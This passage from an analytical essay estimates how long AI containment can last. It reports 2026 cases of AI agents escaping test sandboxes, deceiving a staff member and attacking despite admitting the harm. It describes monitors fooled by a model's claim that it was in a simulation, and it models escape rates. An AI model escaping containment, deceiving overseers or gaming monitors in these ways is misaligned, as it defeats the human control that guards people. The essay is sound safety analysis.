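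Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests. It took days to identify the problem at OpenAI, months at Anthropic and under four days at AISI, according to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Anthropic was working hard on security at the time. In April it began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those tests, the company had relied largely on a single layer of containment, the configuration of the environment, which was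 set up incorrectly.

### Late patches and ignored alarms

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, shows how several small lapses can combine. According to the US Government Accountability Office, attackers got in through a flaw disclosed publicly about two months earlier, because Equifax hadn't applied the available patch to the affected system. A device meant to inspect encrypted traffic wasn't doing so because a digital certificate had expired about ten months earlier and nobody had replaced it. The attackers stayed for 76 days.

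Monitoring can also fail because it produces too many alarms. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that existing tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. Suppose a monitor catches every real incident but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time and could go months without discovering the mistake.

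Something like this happened in Anthropic's checks on its training environments, the tasks it trains models on. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones, but human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, which left bad environments in use longer. During a freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from broken tasks to wrong settings.

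The contained system's own words can make an alarm easier to dismiss. In one of the Irregular tests, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of invalid justification in replications of the AISI test, and similar results in other companies' models. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

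### Can an AI talk its keepers into opening the box?

If a model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor, it might mislead a person too. In Yudkowsky's role-playing games, the guard agreed to listen for at least two hours, and by his account he won three of five. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The guards were volunteers who had approached him, and they weren't risking a career or a catastrophe. The transcripts are still secret. Corwin reported winning 24 of 26 games, but his games had no time limit and he chose which guards to approach, so his higher rate is hard to compare with Yudkowsky's.

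Experiments with real AI systems are larger and better documented. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a persuader in a chat window argued for a particular answer. They chose that answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 60% of the time when it was a human who earned money for succeeding. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

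These studies measured quiz answers and political opinions. Changing someone's mind about a quiz question is much easier than getting a trained guard to break the most important rule of the job, so the percentages don't carry over. The AISI incident comes closer, since an agent used deception on a real person who had something to protect. The attempt failed, but that is only one case, and one from 2022 points the other way. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though as far as anyone knows it wasn't trying to recruit him. He published his conversations with it, which Google said broke its confidentiality rules.

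Over decades, the number of people who can release the system matters as much as how persuadable each one is. Suppose ten people at a time have that power and one is replaced each year. Over 30 years, 40 people will have held it. If each has a 1% chance of ever giving in, the chance that at least one does is 33%. To keep that chance below 10%, each person's would have to be under about 0.26%. Requiring two people to agree would help a great deal, unless the system persuades one and that person then persuades a colleague.

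### Malware that crossed air gaps

Over the years, malware has repeatedly infected computer networks with no outside connection, and people carried most of it in. The most famous example is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and, by one common estimate, disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. The security company Symantec traced an early version to November 2007 or before, but outsiders identified the worm only in June 2010. In 2008 another worm reached classified American military networks, reportedly from an infected drive at a base in the Middle East, and the clean-up took about 14 months.

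Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2021) reviewed 15 years of attacks on air-gapped networks for the security company ESET in *Jumping the Air Gap*. All 17 sets of malicious tools they found used USB drives, and none was confirmed to use the radio or sound signals that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. That is a good reason to worry more about what staff carry in and out than about stray emissions. Staff at these sites had to move files in and out to do their work, and the attackers used those transfers to cross the gap.

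Finding 17 toolkits in 15 years doesn't establish a failure rate of about one a year, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks existed or how many intrusions went undetected. Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020, which suggests the count depends heavily on who is looking.

The comparison with AI containment also has an important flaw. States or well-funded groups outside the network built these tools to get in, and they often had help from people on the ground. A contained AI starts inside and may have no accomplice. But malware from 2007 could do only what its authors had planned, while a capable AI system could study the people and procedures around it and change its approach when something failed.

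### Keeping smallpox in two buildings

The smallpox virus is among the few dangerous things that institutions have deliberately confined for decades. Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977. Dozens of laboratories still held the virus in the mid-1970s, but since the end of 1983 only two at a time have officially kept it. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994 and has since been at the VECTOR institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both sites about every two years.

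| Date | Place | Lapse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | London | A laboratory assistant caught smallpox | Two other people died |
| 1978 | Birmingham, England | A photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory caught it | The photographer died |
| 2014 | Bethesda, Maryland | Staff found six forgotten vials in a cold-storage room | No known infections; two vials held live virus |
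| 2019 | Koltsovo | A gas explosion during building repairs | One worker burned; officials reported no release |

Neither official site has had a known release since 1983. This is a good record, and reducing the number of sites was probably the most important reason for it. But even a perfect record over about 84 site-years can't rule out a hazard rate of 3.5% a year for each site, which is ten times the target for a box.

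The Bethesda vials show how staff turnover can weaken containment. They dated from around 1954, and the laboratory where they were found had passed from one government agency to another in 1972. The people who knew about the vials left, and the list of the freezer's contents was wrong, even though neither the building nor the freezer had failed. For three decades, officials around the world believed that the virus existed in only two places.

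Inspection can fail to correct poor containment, as it did before the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England. An official inquiry found that government advisers had visited the laboratory twice and each time recommended that the work continue, although the facilities fell well short of the required standard. How the virus reached the photographer who was infected is still disputed.

Repairs can be neglected in the same way. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, where scientists had studied it since the 1920s. Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought it had most likely escaped through a leaking drain. Two organisations that shared the site had disagreed over who was responsible for maintaining part of it, and neither had carried out an upgrade that was known to be needed.

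The comparison fails mainly because a virus doesn't look for a way out, so a careless inspector or a leaking drain usually does no harm. A capable AI system could be testing for such lapses all the time, and the AISI agents used an opening in ways the staff hadn't imagined. The virus can also stay in a freezer for years, and researchers need WHO approval to work with it. A contained AI system has to work every day to be worth keeping, and companies want thousands of them rather than two.

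The operators' own aims can weaken containment in both cases. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon while publicly supporting its eradication. A barrier does little good if the institution that maintains it wants to use what it contains.

### Can checks slow the drift?

Operators can do a lot about most of these problems. Suppose a dangerous wrong setting appears once every two years. If staff inspect the box once a year, each mistake lasts about six months on average before they find it, so the box is open for an average of about three months a year. With an automatic daily check, each mistake lasts about half a day, and the box is open for about six hours a year.

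The companies and AISI have moved in this direction. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to have the model first try to escape under close supervision, and to check that the task has a solution. A real-time monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI resumed most of the work about two months after disclosing the incident. In another post (2026), AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

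Rotation helps against other kinds of wear. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, recommends short-lived credentials, which limit the use of anything an earlier agent leaves behind. It also recommends practicing emergency shutdowns. Rotating the staff who talk to the system would give it less time to win any one of them over. But it would also increase the number of people who have ever had access and lose some of their knowledge of how the containment works, which is how the vials in Bethesda were forgotten.

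An automatic check can only compare the containment with what its operators intended, so it would have caught the unwanted connection in Irregular's tests but missed the one in AISI's, which somebody had approved. For approved openings, an expiry date is a better remedy, because access then ends unless someone argues for it again. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and no longer grants it by default. Staff could still renew a permission every six months without thinking, as the Birmingham inspectors more or less did.

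The checks also need maintenance, as Equifax's blind inspection device showed. Operators can test them by planting harmless faults, such as a connection that should be closed or an old password that should no longer work, and timing how long staff take to report them. If staff miss two faults out of ten, the operators have learned something about their own containment that they could not learn from records of past escapes.

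## What rate of erosion does the record support?

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants often have to judge a system that has never failed, so they have worked out how much confidence a clean record justifies. Their methods also work for containment if they are adjusted for an AI system that looks for flaws.

### What is a clean record worth?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for *T* years without failing. They assumed that it fails at a constant rate, which nobody knows. If an observer starts with no opinion and treats every rate as equally likely (a flat prior), the chance that the program runs for another *t* years without failing is

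*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A program with failure rate λ runs for *T* years without failing with probability e^(−λ*T*), so each year without a failure makes high rates less plausible. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the formula, and the average rate is 1/*T* a year.

| Clean years so far | Average failure rate | Chance of 10 more years | Chance of 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 14% |
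| 15 | 6.7% | 60% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 83% | 63% |
| 270 | 0.37% | 96% | 90% |

After 15 clean years, a barrier has an even chance of lasting another 15 and a one-in-three chance of lasting another 30. A 90% chance of lasting another 30 years requires 270 clean years. That is fewer than the 850 box-years needed to show with 95% confidence that the hazard rate is below 0.35%, because a 90% chance requires only that the average rate be low.

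Different starting beliefs change these figures, but not enough to make a short record sufficient. One common alternative to the flat prior, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the chance of 30 more years from 33% to 58%, and a 90% chance then requires 128 clean years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who wants confidence in a typical life of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

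The formula gives seL4's verified code, which has gone 17 years without a functional-correctness defect, only a 36% chance of going another 30 years without one. This seems too pessimistic, because the formula doesn't account for the proof.

### What if people repair the flaws they find?

The formula also assumes that nobody changes the program. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, studied the opposite case, in which a program starts with *N* flaws and people remove each one as soon as it causes a failure. A flaw that shows itself often will probably be gone after *T* years, and one that almost never shows itself does little harm. The worst flaw is in between, with a rate of 1/*T*. It has a 37% chance of surviving the *T* years, so it adds 1/(e*T*) to the expected failure rate. For the whole program, the rate is therefore at most

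*N* / (e*T*)

With *T* at 15 years, the bound is 2.5% a year for one initial flaw and 7.4% for three. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the bound to the chance of surviving a further *t* years. After 15 years of repairs, a program has at least a 62% chance of lasting another 30 years if it began with one flaw, and at least 23% if it began with three. Raising that minimum to 90% takes about 96 years of prior use with one initial flaw and 305 with three.

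These figures assume that repairs are perfect and add no new flaws, and that people learn of flaws from failures, which in a box would mean escapes. The years of repair would have to come from tests in which an escape does no harm, or from other people's use of the same software. If people fix a flaw only after *d* failures, *T* shrinks to *T*/*d*. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. At that pace, 15 years of use count as less than two.

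Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In tests of a command-and-control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the flaws each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary use would almost never reveal such a flaw, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for it to appear by chance.

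### Attack effort as the clock

A barrier can hold indefinitely if nobody attacks it. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) therefore proposed measuring security against the attacker's effort, which includes money, time and skill, and can include practice on another copy of the system. Calendar time then matters only insofar as attackers spend effort during it.

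Anderson gives an example of how years without a published attack can be a misleading sign of security. Banks used special cryptographic processors to protect cash machine PINs, and few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

If attackers spend *k* times as much effort per year in future as they did on average during the clean record of *T* years, the chance that containment lasts another *t* years becomes *T*/(*T* + *kt*).

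| Future effort, *k* | Time to repeat 15 years of past exposure | Chance of 30 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 33% |
| 10 | 18 months | 5% |
| 100 | 8 weeks | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured *k* for containment, but prices give a rough idea. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's attacks on Linux at about $1,280 per flaw. In 2021, Google offered people rewards of 24 to 39 times that amount for an attack on the same kernel. A reward isn't a cost, and many of the 948 flaws were probably easier to exploit than a typical hypervisor flaw. Still, a *k* of 10 is a cautious assumption for a box that will hold a leading model, and 100 is possible.

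Operators can also use many copies of a model to build up a record before they rely on a box. If 100 copies attack a test box for 2.7 years and all fail, the record covers 270 copy-years without an escape, enough for a 90% chance of holding one copy for 30 years. The same record gives only an 8% chance of holding 100 copies for that long. It is weaker evidence if the copies in the test didn't try as hard as the contained ones will, or if they all looked for weaknesses in the same places.

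### How much does another layer add?

The earlier example of two layers with a common cause can be written as a formula. If each layer has a hazard rate of *h*, and a share β of its failures defeats the other layer too, the box fails at a rate of about

β*h* + ((1 − β)*h*)²

With *h* at 10% and β at one in ten, the two-layer failure rate is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8% a year, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. Over 30 years, the common cause reduces the chance of holding from 74% to 58%. A third layer with the same common cause would lower the yearly rate only to about 1.1%, because the 1% from the common cause would remain. For two layers to meet the 0.35% target, each would have to fail in fewer than about 2.8% of years.

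Layers can fail for the same reason even when different people build them. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

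Separate products can also share software. In October 2026 the cloud company Vercel confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, which a researcher had found through its bounty program. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) explains that Vercel runs customers' code in Firecracker, which relies on KVM. An operator who put one KVM-based sandbox behind another might count two barriers, even though a single flaw could defeat both. β in the formula would then be much higher than one in ten.

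### The chance that a layer has no flaw

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can shut down its reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it has no design faults might be believable. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to use such a claim. They call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, and they bound the chance that both systems fail when needed by

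*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

Here *C* is the chance of a common cause, *P*A is the chance that the complex system fails on a given occasion, and *P*B is the chance that the simple one is imperfect. With their illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*A and 1 in 100 for *P*B, the result is about 2 in 100,000.

Multiplying *P*A by *P*B is valid because perfection is a property of the whole design. A hard case may make the complex system fail, but it doesn't change whether the simple one contains a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. This assumption is pessimistic for a reactor but reasonable for AI containment, since an AI system that had broken one layer could go on to look for the flaw in the next.

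Whether a layer is free of faults matters most over long periods. A layer with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 96% chance of failing within 30 years, so the box's survival depends almost entirely on the other layer. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the chance that software survives *n* uses as *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that it has no faults and *f* is the chance that it fails on each use if it has any. With *n* in years, *p* at 70% and *f* at 10%, the chance of survival is 80% after 10 years and 71% after 30, and it never falls below 70%.

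A clean record can strengthen this kind of belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor state only part of a belief and then find the worst result consistent with it. Suppose the assessor gives a barrier a 50% chance of having no flaw and has no opinion about the failure rate if it has one. After 15 clean years, the worst case is a failure rate of about 4.6% a year, low enough for the flaw to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause a failure later. Even then, the barrier has a 75% chance of lasting another 30 years. The table applies the same method to other starting beliefs.

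| Belief before the 15 clean years | Chance of 30 more years at the same effort | At ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, no belief in perfection | 33% | 5% |
| 10% chance of no flaw | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 75% | 56% |
| 70% | 87% | 74% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

Much stronger attackers reduce a barrier's chances of holding to almost nothing, unless there is good reason to think it has no flaw, in which case the reduction is only moderate. That reason has to come from outside the record, such as from a proof. Even a proof warrants less than full confidence because its specification may contain mistakes. British nuclear assessors, for example, usually reject any claimed common-cause failure probability below 1 in 100,000.

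### Three boxes

The methods above combine into one formula for the chance that a box holds for *t* years:

e^(−*ct*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*ht*))

Here *p* is the chance that the barrier has no usable flaw, *h* is the rate at which the system inside breaks the barrier if there is a flaw, and *c* is the combined rate of all other failures, including bad settings, approved openings, staff mistakes and faulty hardware. Rates are per year, so 0.1 means about a 10% chance each year and 12 means once a month on average.

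Every input in the next table is an assumption. Where a cell has three values, they are pessimistic, middle and optimistic.

| Assumed input | Ordinary virtual machine | Minimal hypervisor, kept patched | Verified kernel, dedicated offline hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 | 0 | 40%, 70%, 90% |
| *h* per year | 12, 1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 |
| *c* per year | 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.002 |

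The best evidence on the ordinary virtual machine is Trail of Bits' test, in which an OpenAI model worked for hours with little help. The model first escaped using flaws that were already public. After the tester installed every update, the model used flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached users, and after the tester rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the newest source code, the model found new flaws. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (October 2026) describes another flaw that could let a guest take over part of the host's virtual machine software in particular setups. A *p* of zero therefore seems fair. One escape a month is slow compared with the test, and the two lower rates assume that the system seldom tries or that monitors stop most attempts.

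Firecracker withstood the same test, but Vercel had confirmed the KVM flaw by October 3, after opening its bounty program in August. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a guest could read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes but could take control of the host only in laboratory tests. A November flaw that exposed 127 gigabytes of host memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean is easier to avoid. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), it affected AMD machines with nested virtualization, which a minimal box can leave off. The middle value of *h* would follow if updates added one usable flaw every two years and the contained system found a fifth of them before defenders did.

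The verified box is the seL4 design described earlier, but with no network connection. The values of *p* are based on the earlier estimates for its unproved software, which ranged from 40% to 86%. The optimistic value of 90% assumes further review.

The middle value of *c* for this box comes from smallpox storage. The two official sites that hold the virus have gone about 84 site-years without a known release, which under the flat prior gives an average rate of 1.2% a year. For the connected boxes, the assumed *c* is ten times as high. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had failures through openings in 2026, but nobody has counted how many boxes were running without a failure.

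| Chance of holding | Ordinary virtual machine | Minimal hypervisor | Verified kernel, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | under 0.01%, 33%, 80% | 55%, 82%, 96% | 82%, 96%, 99% |
| 10 years | under 0.01%, under 0.01%, 11% | 0.2%, 14%, 67% | 32%, 73%, 94% |
| 30 years | under 0.01%, under 0.01%, 0.1% | under 0.01%, 0.2%, 30% | 16%, 53%, 87% |

Expressed as a constant hazard rate, the risk over the 30 years ranges from 20% a year to near certainty for the ordinary virtual machine, from 4% to 45% for the minimal hypervisor, and from 0.5% to 6% for the verified box, whose middle value is 2.1%. All of these rates are above the 0.35% target.

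The ranges aren't confidence intervals, and someone with different assumptions could reasonably arrive at very different figures for any of the boxes. The order of the three boxes is much more reliable. It would reverse only if the verified box were worse at isolating programs than software many times its size, or if its operators were unusually careless.

### Which assumption matters most?

How fast the system finds a way out is the most important input for the ordinary virtual machine, but it hardly matters for the verified box. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

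| Input changed | Range | Chance of holding for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other failures, *c* | 0.03 to 0.002 a year | 29% to 67% |
| Chance of no flaw, *p* | 40% to 90% | 32% to 67% |
| Speed of finding a flaw, *h* | 0.3 to 0.05 a year | 52% to 57% |

The human and physical parts of the box therefore matter at least as much as the proof. Littlewood and Rushby think a chance of imperfection as low as 1 in 100 is credible for a very simple, heavily analysed system. Even with *p* at 99%, the verified box would have only a 73% chance of lasting 30 years unless *c* also fell. With *p* at 95%, a 90% chance of lasting that long would require *c* to be below about 0.19% a year, or one failure in 530 years.

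The same limit applies to better software in the minimal hypervisor box. If operators added a second, equally good hypervisor, and one failure in ten had a common cause, the middle estimate of the chance of lasting ten years would rise from 14% to 31%. Most of the remaining risk would come from openings and mistakes, which neither hypervisor can prevent.

### Should operators rebuild the box?

An unpatched virtual machine would soon have published flaws, so operators of the first two boxes have to keep updating them. Whether to update the verified box is a harder choice. With the middle values, its barrier alone has a 71% chance of lasting 30 years if nobody changes it. If operators replace it every six years with a new design that has its own 30% chance of a flaw, the chance of lasting falls to 48%. Replacing the barrier does as well as leaving it unchanged only if each version is much safer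 than the last. For example, if the chance of a flaw fell from 30% to 20%, 10%, 5% and finally 2%, the barrier would have a 73% chance of lasting.

Operators may have to replace the hardware, but they can keep most of the verified code and recheck the proofs for the new processor. Anderson points out that newly added code tends to determine how reliable a mature program is, which is another reason to change as little as possible.

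Rebuilding the box also weakens the evidence from the old one, and strictly speaking the clean record starts again at zero. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues have developed a cautious way to use an old system's record when judging its replacement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to self-driving vehicles that move to a new setting. In its example, 200 clean tests in the new setting give 84% confidence, and another 1,000 from the old setting raise this only to about 90%. The example also assumes the new setting is probably easier, with fewer adverse situations. A stronger AI model makes a box's setting harder, so the box's old record would be even weaker evidence.

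Aircraft certifiers handle a lack of evidence by extending trust in steps. Rushby and colleagues explain that certifiers at first need confidence only about a new aircraft type's first six months or so of service, when few are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next period and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars. Operators of a box could similarly begin with one weak model and short permits. But under the flat prior, a box with one clean year has only a 3% chance of lasting 30 more, whether its operators permit those years all at once or in steps. Short permits help only because operators can stop early, for instance when someone finds a flaw in a copy of the box.

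### One fixed model or ever stronger ones

Keeping the same model for decades would give the defenders a growing advantage, because they could use newer models than the one inside to search the box for flaws. If *h* and *c* for the minimal hypervisor start at their middle values and both halve every five years, the chance of holding for 30 years rises from 0.2% to 24%. But few companies would want to run a 2026 model in 2056.

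If operators keep putting in stronger models, the risk can grow instead. With *h* doubling every five years and *c* unchanged, the minimal hypervisor's chance of lasting ten years falls from 14% to 4%. For the verified box, even a model that found every flaw at once would reduce the chance of lasting 30 years only from 53% to 52%. Better persuasion and cleverer use of openings would reduce it more. If *c* started at 1% a year and doubled every ten years, the chance would fall to 26%. It could fall further if stronger models discovered kinds of flaw that nobody considered when estimating *p*.

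Published forecasts are more useful for estimating the speed of attacks than for estimating how long containment will last. An October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. The same update said AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out complete attacks without human guidance. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human guidance. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) expects existing attacks to become faster and cheaper through 2028, with only some attackers using the most advanced abilities early on.

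Neither forecast covers the full lifetime of a box that has to last 30 years. If attack effort doubled every five years, it would reach 64 times today's level by year 30, and the box would have faced about 454 years' worth of attacks at today's rate. Under the flat prior, a box that had already gone 15 years without a failure at today's rate would have only a 3% chance of surviving those attacks.
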